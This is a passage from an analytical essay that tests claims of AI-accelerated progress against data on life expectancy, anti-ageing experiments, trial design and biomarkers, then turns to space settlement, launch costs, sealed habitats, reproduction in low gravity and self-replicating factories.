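In 1990 the demographer Jay Olshansky predicted that average life expectancy was unlikely to pass about 85. He and his colleagues returned to the question in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. According to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by six and a half years since 1990, which is about 2.2 years per decade.

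Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, the exceptions are South Korea and Hong Kong, probably because their big improvements came late. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100 at current death rates. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that Olshansky's team thought 15% of women and 5% of men reaching 100 would be optimistic for most countries this century, unless somebody develops drugs that slow ageing.

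One reason for the slowdown is that each further year takes a larger cut in deaths. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* gives the team's figures: raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take 9.5% fewer deaths at every age, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take 20.3% fewer. (The figure for men fits the eight-year rule. The one for women looks too high, since by that rule a 20% cut should add more than two years.)

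The slowdown is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Olshansky's team tested whether countries had kept up a gain of three years per decade, which is faster than the 2.4 years per decade that women in the record-holding country averaged from 1840. Falling short of that benchmark doesn't show that people are near a biological limit.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, looked for signs of a limit to life expectancy in 450 regions of western Europe. Gains slowed most in the regions that were furthest behind, whereas a nearby limit should have slowed the leading regions most. The slowdown was also strongly associated with deaths between ages 55 and 74, well below any plausible limit. In the leading tenth of regions, men's life expectancy rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s. Women's gains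 fell from 60 days a year to 44, too large a drop to fit the abstract's description of progress as "remarkably stable".

Following people by year of birth gives a more pessimistic result. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. The highest national life expectancy had risen by almost half a year with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. The forecasts put later gains at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. In Switzerland, their worked example, more than half of the slowdown occurred because deaths before the age of five were already so rare that reducing them further could add little to life expectancy.

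Biologists who work on ageing mostly accept the data but object to the word "implausible". Aubrey de Grey, who heads a foundation for research on reversing ageing, complained that the paper shows only what happens without a breakthrough and gives no reason to think one won't come. Olshansky has called the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", so he and his critics disagree less about the past than about the chance of a breakthrough. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Both agreed that this would need a breakthrough, and Austad has not changed his mind.

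Average life expectancy could also rise without any new discovery. By 2014 the richest 1% of American women were living to 89, about 10 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the richest 1% of men were living to 87, about 15 years longer than the poorest 1%.

The current pace is slow by any of these measures. Japanese women's life expectancy, the highest in the world, rose by 0.20 years to 87.33 in 2025, according to Japan Today's *Japanese women lead world in life expectancy for 41st straight year*. At that rate, it would reach 150 in about 313 years. Extrapolations like this put very long lives centuries away. At ten times the pace, it would take about 31 years.

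### A doubled lifespan and escape velocity

Amodei expects AI to deliver a century of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and he lists a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 among the results. He argues that this would be "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He accepts that slowing ageing is a different problem from preventing early deaths, but relies on the long-run trend having been smooth.

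That trend is a poor guide here. Much of the earlier doubling came from saving children, each of whom gained perhaps 60 or 70 years, and Andrade and colleagues found that rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. Saving an 80-year-old from a heart attack adds less than ten years on average, because something else soon goes wrong. Amodei also points out that some turtles live for 200 years, which shows that an animal's body can last that long but not that doctors could make a human body last as long.

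Amodei adds that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", where remaining life expectancy rises by more than a year each year. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) was an early defense of this idea. If a treatment gives a 60-year-old 20 more years, researchers have those 20 years to develop a better one.

By the eight-year rule, a person's risk of death stops rising only if the death rate at each age falls by roughly 8.3% a year, which halves it every eight years. Death rates among older people in rich countries have typically fallen by 1% to 2% a year, so progress would have to become about four to eight times as fast and stay that fast for decades. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports a 4.6% fall in the age-adjusted American death rate in 2025. But one year is weak evidence of a trend, and part of the fall probably came from fewer drug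 overdoses.

So a tenfold speed-up could in principle be enough. But later treatments would have to deal with damage nobody has seen yet. No one has verifiably lived past 122, so nobody knows what would kill people at 140. Researchers could learn something from animals and the oldest patients, but they might discover some of these problems only as treated people reached each new age.

### Lifespan experiments in animals

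The most reliable mouse experiments come from the Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US National Institute on Aging. Three laboratories give the same drug to genetically varied mice and record how long they live. This guards against a common mistake, in which a drug seems to work only because the untreated mice were unhealthy and died young.

| Treatment | Start | Increase in lifespan |
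|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin (2009) | 20 months | 14% in females, 9% in males (age by which 90% had died) |
| Rapamycin at higher doses (2014) | 9 months | 26% in females, 23% in males (median) |
| Rapamycin with acarbose (2022) | 9 months | 28% in females, 34% in males (median) |

Rapamycin suppresses the immune system in transplant patients, and acarbose is a diabetes drug. The 2009 result surprised many researchers because the mice were already the equivalent of about 60 in human years when treatment began. Other groups have found effects of a similar size. In 2025 a German team combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib and raised median lifespan by 35% in female mice and 27% in males. In a 2024 experiment with 960 female mice, those that ate 40% less lived 34 months on average instead of 25.

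Amodei writes that existing drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but gives no source. The upper end of that range is well above what the best-replicated mouse experiments have found.

A 30% gain would add about 24 years to a human life of 80 years, but effects tend to shrink in longer-lived animals. Changing one gene can double a tiny worm's life. Mutations in related genes lengthen a mouse's life by up to about half, and people in Ecuador with a similar mutation rarely get cancer or diabetes but don't clearly live longer. Two American experiments, each lasting more than 20 years, fed rhesus monkeys about 30% less. The monkeys lived longer in one but not the other, perhaps because one laboratory's comparison group could overeat.

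Dogs are a useful middle case because they live in human homes and many die within 10 to 13 years. Loyal is testing a daily pill, LOY-002, in about 1,300 older dogs. In 2025 the FDA agreed that the pill had a reasonable expectation of working. This lower standard could let Loyal sell the pill before the trial ends, if it also meets the safety and manufacturing rules. The trial still has to show whether the dogs live longer. Loyal is also developing LOY-003 for large breeds, which die younger than small ones. A company announcement, *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannta* (2026), places it in early development as of November. The Dog Aging Project, a university programme, is testing rapamycin in a trial planned for 580 dogs.

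### Making old cells young

Reprogramming is the most direct attempt to reverse ageing. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto showed that four proteins can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A body can't survive if its heart cells stop working as heart cells, and mice that keep producing all four proteins develop tumours or organ failure. Partial reprogramming switches the proteins on only briefly, which researchers hope will make cells younger without changing their type.

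In 2016 a Californian team used short bursts of the four proteins on mice with a disease that resembles rapid ageing, and the mice lived about a third longer. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard left out the protein most closely linked to cancer and used the other three to restore some vision in mice with damaged optic nerves.

The company Rejuvenate Bio then tried the three proteins on normal mice that were already 124 weeks old. Half of the untreated mice died within about 9 weeks, while half of the treated mice lived at least 18.5 weeks. The company correctly reported this as a 109% increase in remaining lifespan, but total lifespan rose by only about 7%.

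The first human trial began in 2026. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes how in April an ophthalmologist in California injected ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. ER-100, which Sinclair helped invent, is a virus that carries the genes for the three proteins into cells. Patients take an antibiotic for 56 days to switch the genes on.

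Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* gives results for the first three glaucoma patients. None had a serious side effect by day 56, and two could detect fainter light at 28% or more of the points in a standard vision test. The safety result is encouraging, but the vision result is very weak evidence of rejuvenation, because there were only three patients and no comparison group, and people often improve on this test with practice. The company is now trying three times the dose. The trial's design makes such steps slow. According to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for safety in people with glaucoma*, after the first patient receives each new dose, no one else can receive it for 28 days while independent experts review the data.

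An eye is also an easier place to start than a whole body, because it is small and largely enclosed. To slow ageing throughout the body, doctors would have to deliver the right dose to many organs without causing cancer in any of them. The first injection in a person came 20 years after Yamanaka's discovery.

### How long would a human trial take?

Human trials of a drug against ageing would not take decades if the drug had a large, immediate effect in old people. People often assume that trials of anti-ageing drugs are hopelessly slow, and Spooky (2026), in *Company Develops Drug That Allegedly Slows Biological Aging in Dogs*, writes that they "would literally take decades".

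What matters in such a trial is the number of deaths, since only deaths can reveal a difference between the two groups. If half the people get the drug, the usual approximation is

deaths needed = 42 / (ln(1 − cut))²

where "cut" is the fraction by which the drug lowers the death rate. The 42 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and asking for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

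Suppose a trial enrols 10,000 people with a yearly mortality of 2.5%, typical of Americans in their early seventies, and treats half of them. If the drug cuts deaths by 20%, the trial needs about 840 deaths to detect the effect. The untreated half would have about 125 deaths in the first year and the treated half 100, so the trial would take nearly four years. If the drug cuts deaths by 50%, the trial needs only about 90 deaths, which it would reach roughly six months after enrolment.

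A real trial comes close to the first of these figures. In a study of the weight-loss drug semaglutide in 17,604 people with heart disease, deaths from any cause were 19% lower in the treated group. The estimate was based on 833 deaths over a little more than three years.

Both calculations assume that the drug works at once, but a drug that only slows ageing would lower the risk of death gradually. If it halves the speed of ageing from the first day, then after one year the risk of death is just 4% lower than it would have been without the drug, and after five years it is about 20% lower.

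| Effect of the drug | Deaths needed | Time after enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk of death at once, like becoming eight years younger | 90 | 6 months |
| Cuts the risk by 20% at once | 840 | Nearly 4 years |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 1,900 | About 6.5 years |

A treatment that reverses ageing would therefore be much quicker to prove than one that slows it. In either case, researchers would want to see deaths from many unrelated causes fall together, because a very good heart drug could reduce total deaths without affecting ageing.

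Such trials are cheaper in dogs. If 15% of Loyal's 1,300 dogs would die each year without treatment and the pill cut that rate by 20%, about 175 would die in the trial's first year, compared with 225 of the 10,000 people.

The calculation becomes hopeless for young people. Only slightly more than one in a thousand 30-year-old Americans dies each year, mostly from accidents, overdoses and violence, so a drug against ageing would prevent hardly any of these deaths. Waiting to see whether someone who is 30 today reaches 150 would take until 2146. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without being able to tell.

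### What a biomarker would change

Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows quickly whether a treatment is working. With one, researchers could test a drug on a few hundred 40-year-olds for a year instead of following thousands of 70-year-olds until they die.

The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath published one that used 353 sites and typically estimated a person's age to within about four years. But a clock that gave everyone's exact calendar age would be useless in a drug trial, because it would give the same result for a healthy 70-year-old and a dying one. Researchers designed later clocks to predict illness and death instead.

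Ageing clocks don't always agree. An American trial randomly assigned 220 healthy adults to eat normally or to aim for 25% fewer calories for two years, and the second group cut their intake by about 12%. One clock, which estimates the speed of ageing, showed a slowdown of 2% to 3%. Two others, which estimate how old the body is, showed no significant change. The diet may have slowed ageing slightly, or it may only have altered whatever the first clock measures.

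The problem is worse for reprogramming, because the treatment changes the same chemical marks that the clocks measure. Life Biosciences reports that ER-100 restored those marks in animals, but its report of better nerve cell function is more persuasive.

Even when a measurement predicts death very well, improving it may not prolong life. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, so they prescribed drugs to suppress them. Two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. When researchers tested them against a placebo, 63 of 755 treated patients died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Similarly, in the 2024 mouse experiment, the animals whose weight and blood sugar improved most did not live the longest.

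The FDA accepts a reduction in LDL cholesterol, a biomarker, as evidence that a drug works, because trials of several kinds of drug have found that lowering it prevents heart attacks. *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill* (Fidler, 2026) reports that one such drug was approved in July, years before the trial that counts heart attacks was due to finish. To validate an ageing clock in the same way, researchers would need several treatments that lengthen human life and others that don't, and would have to show that the clock's readings distinguish the two groups. No drug has yet been shown to slow human ageing, so the first trials will probably have to count deaths or diseases.

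### What AI could speed up

Suppose that a large extension of life takes three generations of treatment, each building on the results of the last. Each generation takes two years of design, three years of tests in mice and five years of trials in people. These numbers are guesses. The changes in the table are cumulative.

| What changes | Years per generation | Total | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
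| Nothing | 10 | 30 years | 1 |
| AI makes design instant | 8 | 24 years | 1.25 |
| Tests use mice that are already old, and take one year | 6 | 18 years | 1.7 |
| A trusted biomarker, or a very large effect, cuts human trials to one year | 2 | 6 years | 5 |

AI has already helped with design. In 2025 OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In cells in a dish, the new versions raised early markers of reprogramming more than 50-fold compared with the originals. This is still far from showing that the proteins can lengthen life. Judging by the table, faster design alone saves only a fifth of the time.

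AI could probably help more by finding a better biomarker. Many finished trials stored blood samples from people whose later illnesses and deaths are on record, so an AI could test thousands of possible measurements without waiting for anyone to age. But it could not supply the missing case, a treatment known to slow ageing in people. Letting an AI search for drugs that improve a clock's reading is also risky, since it might find ones that change only the reading. Amodei has this risk in mind when he asks for a biomarker that people can't game.

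The table's six-year case leaves out the time needed to validate the biomarker. If validation took four years and had to come first, the total would be ten years and the speed-up factor would fall to 3. A treatment with a very large effect in old people would avoid this delay, because a trial could prove it within months by counting deaths alone. No treatment tested in animals so far has had an effect that large when started late in life, unless the effect is measured by remaining lifespan, as Rejuvenate Bio did.

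For people who are already old, these differences determine who benefits. By the eight-year rule, about a third of today's 80-year-olds would die during a six-year wait, and almost all of them would die during a 30-year wait. Among today's 60-year-olds, the figures are about 8% and 76%.

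## Applying the method to space settlement

A space settlement is a community that could sustain itself and grow even if no more ships came from Earth. Antarctic stations, where about a thousand people spend each winter, are outposts rather than settlements. The people there can breathe the air, but they would run out of food and fuel without supplies. A Moon base supplied from Earth would also be an outpost. Such a base could exist within a few years, but a settlement may take much longer.

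Machines could also expand through space without people. Robot factories need no food, air or children, so most of the biological obstacles would not apply to them. It is often unclear whether forecasts of "space colonisation" refer to people or machines. The same is true of Bostrom's list, which includes self-reproducing probes.

| Obstacle | What is missing | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
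| Closed life support | Mostly knowledge | Sealed habitats that run for years |
| Pregnancy and childhood in low gravity | Knowledge | Animal studies, then children |
| Radiation | Some knowledge, more industry | A few metres of soil over every home |
| Launch and power | Industry | Cheap, frequent flights, and many solar panels or reactors |
| Local manufacture | Both | Factories that make most of their own parts |

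Radiation involves both kinds of obstacle. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.65 millisieverts a day on the surface of Mars. At that rate, an unshielded person would pass NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in about two and a half years. Thick soil would block most of the radiation, so protection would mostly require digging. The effects of a lifetime of small doses of cosmic rays are less clear, because most data on human exposure come from other kinds of radiation.

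### Launch costs and the return to the Moon

SpaceX's share prospectus, *S-1/A* (2026), gives a historical average of $18,500 to put a kilogram into orbit, and about $2,700 for the first version of its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010. Customers now pay $2,700 to $3,000, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. Inflation has lowered the price in real terms, but the quoted price has hardly changed in 16 years, even though SpaceX has learned to reuse its boosters. The company carries more than 80% of the mass that reaches orbit, so it is under little pressure to pass on its savings.

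Even these prices understate what customers pay per kilogram. Zou and Burch point out in *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* that such figures divide the price of a launch by the most the rocket could carry, but a customer who books a whole rocket also pays for any unused capacity.

SpaceX hopes that its much larger rocket, Starship, will cut the historical average by at least 99%, to $185 per kilogram or less. The Next Web gives a more ambitious target of $10 to $100, which assumes a vehicle costing $90 million can fly 100 times. If each flight carries 100 tonnes, the cost of building the vehicle comes to $9 per kilogram over 100 flights, $90 over ten and $900 if it flies once. Fuel, repairs and staff are extra. So Starship might undercut Falcon 9 with very little reuse, but each vehicle would have to fly dozens of times to reach the lowest targets.

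Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, after thirteen suborbital tests (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, SpaceX tried to recover the whole rocket, which nobody had done before. The booster fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded (AsiaOne, *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted*, 2026). The upper stage came back after 22.5 hours, and mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it (Boyle, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, 2026).

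ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that SpaceX officials said the catch demonstrated full reusability, since they had already caught three boosters. That claim seems premature, because SpaceX has not recovered both the booster and the upper stage from one flight, and by mid-November no upper stage had gone to orbit twice. To carry a heavy load to the Moon or Mars, a Starship must also refuel from others in orbit, which SpaceX had not yet tried.

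Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026) reports that NASA plans to practice docking with two lunar landers in Earth orbit in summer 2027, land on the Moon in 2028, and build a base near its south pole. NASA expects to choose between Starship and Blue Origin's lander about a year before the landing. Zou and Burch note that Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on the launchpad in May.

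NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants to recover the urgency of the Apollo programme, which went from its first crewed flight to a landing in nine months. Apollo is a good precedent for speed but also a warning, because nobody has returned to the Moon since the last crew left in 1972.

### Sealed habitats

In September 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare glass complex in Arizona with a farm, a small rainforest and a tiny ocean. They stayed for two years and grew about four-fifths of their food, though they were often hungry. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. Most of the pollinating insects died out, while ants flourished.

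The loss of oxygen puzzled everyone for months. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming it and giving off carbon dioxide, but there was too little carbon dioxide in the air to account for the loss. The building's concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide. Chemists already understood both processes, so a better designer might have foreseen the problem, but people found it by running the experiment.

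Later tests have been smaller. Two crews of four took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed habitat in Beijing, over 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the organisers reported recycling about 98% of its materials. The International Space Station now recovers about 98% of its water, but its food comes from Earth. None of these tests lasted long enough to show that a habitat could support a family for decades.

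A settlement on Mars could tolerate some leaks and imperfect recycling, because it could melt ice for water and make oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the air. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen this way between 2021 and 2023.

AI cannot shorten a ten-year test of a sealed habitat, however well it designs the habitat, but ten different designs can be tested at the same time on Earth. Few such tests have been run since 1993, more because of limited funding than because they are difficult.

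### Pregnancy and childhood away from Earth

Apparently no mammal has yet gone from conception to birth in space. In 1979 a Soviet satellite carried male and female rats that could mate in orbit. None gave birth, though two females may have conceived and lost the pregnancies. Rats that spent part of a pregnancy in orbit have had healthy pups after returning to Earth.

Japanese researchers have tested other stages. They kept freeze-dried mouse sperm on the space station for almost six years, then used it on Earth to produce healthy pups. The result is encouraging about radiation, but the experiment did not test the effects of gravity. In 2021 astronauts thawed early mouse embryos and grew them for four days. Some developed normally to the stage just before an embryo implants in the womb, but most of the difficult development comes after that.

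Childhood may be a separate problem. In 1998, young rats spent 16 days on a space shuttle at the age when rats normally learn to move around. Months later, they still rolled over differently from rats raised on the ground.

All these animals were nearly weightless, but the Moon has one-sixth of Earth's gravity and Mars has 38%. A small Japanese centrifuge on the space station has kept adult mice at lunar gravity for about a month, which largely prevented their muscles from shrinking. Nobody has raised a mammal from conception to adulthood at either level. NASA could have begun such studies long ago, but in 2005 it cancelled a larger centrifuge that would have housed rodents on the station.

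### The case for waiting

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that people should not try to settle space soon. They started out as enthusiasts and changed their minds while researching the book. They say that too little is known about having children in space or running a closed habitat, and that cheaper rockets will not supply that knowledge. They also reject Mars as a refuge, because Earth would be easier to live on even after a nuclear war or severe climate change.

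Some of the Weinersmiths' strongest arguments are political. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory, but governments disagree about mining, and the best sites on the Moon are few and small. A race for them could start a conflict on Earth. The Weinersmiths recommend working out the biology, ecology and law before sending a large population, an approach they call "wait-and-go-big".

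Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, has argued since the 1990s that people will solve such problems by going. His argument is reasonable for adults who volunteer to test greenhouses or machinery, but much less convincing for pregnancy and childhood, because a child cannot volunteer.

The Weinersmiths also doubt that a small community could make everything it needs, or that anyone would profit from paying for it. Capable robots would weaken the first objection by doing jobs that now need thousands of specialists. As for profit, SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus that it expects to start putting data centres in orbit as early as 2028, and that a presence on the Moon would let it build far more computing power. These claims are not independent evidence of demand, and even if the demand is real, data centres would give companies a reason to send machines rather than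 families.

### Waiting for planets and children

Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey about every 26 months, so a decade has four or five launch windows. A ship takes roughly seven months to arrive. If something breaks on landing, engineers have about 19 months to redesign it before the next window.

Learning from crews who come home takes longer. A round trip lasts about two and a half years, so anything doctors learn by examining the returning crew can't be used until the second launch window after that crew's departure. Only two such rounds fit in a decade.

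If the machinery for a settlement needs ten rounds of redesign, one per Mars launch window, the work will take almost 22 years. AI that made planning instant would not shorten this, because the engineers already have 19 months to spare between rounds. It would shorten the work to six and a half years if it reduced the number of rounds to three. On the Moon, which is about three days away, ten rounds at three-month intervals would take two and a half years. Rehearsing there, or in a vacuum chamber on Earth, could remove many of the rounds on Mars, and a workshop on Mars that made its own spare parts would not have to wait for launch windows.

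Nobody can make children grow up faster. Mice can produce three generations within a year, while a rhesus monkey takes around five years from conception to breeding age.

| Evidence demanded before many families move | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Three generations of mice | 1 year |
| The same, then monkeys raised to adulthood | 6 years |
| The same, then a first group of children raised to adulthood | About 26 years |

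These times begin only when a suitable laboratory exists. Animal studies could replace some of the human evidence, or at least reveal the worst dangers. If monkeys grew up healthy on the Moon, they would probably also do so in the stronger gravity of Mars. If they did not, researchers still wouldn't know whether monkeys could grow up healthy on Mars, and would need to test this in an orbiting centrifuge set to 38% of Earth's gravity.

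A large enough centrifuge could also make the question unnecessary. The radius of a spinning habitat follows from

radius = gravity / (spin rate)²

with the spin rate in radians per second. At two turns a minute, which most people could probably get used to, a habitat needs a radius of 85 metres for Martian gravity and 224 metres for Earth's. Families in the larger one would not have to find out whether children can grow up in low gravity. They would need far more material, though, including shielding against radiation, which turns a biological problem into an industrial one.

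### Factories that copy themselves

The fastest proposed way to build industry in space is a factory that builds more factories. In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education convened a study group in California to look into this. Freitas and Gilbreath edited its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). One chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes an automated lunar factory that could build duplicates of itself, which could then do the same.

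The group imagined landing a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would dig up lunar soil, and a processing plant would separate it into useful materials. Workshops would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts into more robots, plants and workshops. Freitas and Merkle describe several fallbacks in case full automation proved too hard, such as controlling the machines from Earth or having people live in the factory.

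Copying matters because production is much slower without it. In an example that Freitas and Merkle take from a NASA working group, a 100-tonne plant that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years to produce a million tonnes. If the plant and its copies each made one new plant a year for the first twelve years, there would be 4,096 plants, which could together produce the million tonnes in another 18 months.

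Ten million tonnes would give each of a million settlers ten tonnes of buildings and equipment. A factory that starts at 100 tonnes would have to grow 100,000-fold to reach that mass, which takes about 16.6 doublings. That is about 17 years if the factory doubles every year and about 83 if it doubles every five. After the first decade, the faster factory would have reached about 100,000 tonnes and the slower one only 400.

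This calculation leaves out wear. A factory that doubles every five years adds about 15% to its mass each year. If 10% of its machinery wears out annually, its net growth is only about 5%.

| Doubling time before wear | No wear | 10% wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 years | 18 years |
| 5 years | 83 years | About 240 years |

At 15% wear, the slower factory would stop growing. Reliability therefore matters far more for slow replicators than for fast ones, and nobody knows how long such machines would last in abrasive lunar dust.

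The other big assumption is that the factory can make nearly all of its own parts, a property engineers call closure. Freitas and Merkle report that a volunteer project to update the NASA design aimed for 99% closure by weight, with the last 1% to be reduced later. At 99% closure, a factory that grew to 10 million tonnes would import 100,000 tonnes, more than 13 times the 7,400 tonnes SpaceX had put into orbit by March 2026. That would take 1,000 full Starship loads, not counting refueling flights. At 90% closure, it would take 10,000 loads.

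The missing parts would probably include computer chips, which are light but are made in some of the most complicated factories on Earth. A lunar industry could grow enormous while importing its chips, but a community that depended on those imports would not be a settlement, because its machines would gradually fail if shipments stopped.

Growth also must not slow as the factory spreads to poorer ground and needs more power, and somebody has to build the first factory. No one has yet built a factory on Earth that makes 99% of its own parts from raw rock, let alone one that runs without people. AI could help a great deal with the design and control of the robots, which were among the weakest points of the plan in 1980. The factory's doubling time, rather than the speed of thought, would then set the pace.

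### From one planet to the universe

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extend the idea to other galaxies. They assume that people can eventually reproduce anything nature does, and that "any task that can be performed, can be automated". On those assumptions, machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, and turning that material into working collectors would take five years. The new collectors would supply power to launch more material. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

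The swarm grows quickly despite the five-year cycle. By their figures, a square kilometre of panels powers the launch of enough material in five years to make about 670 more. The complete swarm is about 42 million billion times the size of the first array, so building it takes only about six cycles. If each cycle multiplied the collectors by ten, the job would take 83 years, and if each doubled them, about 276. The model limits growth by energy and processing time, so it assumes that the diggers, refineries and launchers can multiply just as quickly, a much stronger assumption than five years of processing.

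The six hours in the title are the time the swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light, two for each of 762 million galaxies. This assumes that each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg defend that figure by pointing out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree, but an acorn draws on soil, air and water. Molecular manufacturing might produce replicators that small, if it works. With a 500-tonne replicator, their upper bound, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years.

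Neither figure includes the journey. At 80% of the speed of light, a probe would take more than five years to reach the nearest star and billions of years to reach the farthest of those galaxies, and no amount of intelligence would shorten either trip. Armstrong and Sandberg expect AI and self-replicating machines to become available at some point "over the next few millennia", so they don't give a date for the start of the 31 years.
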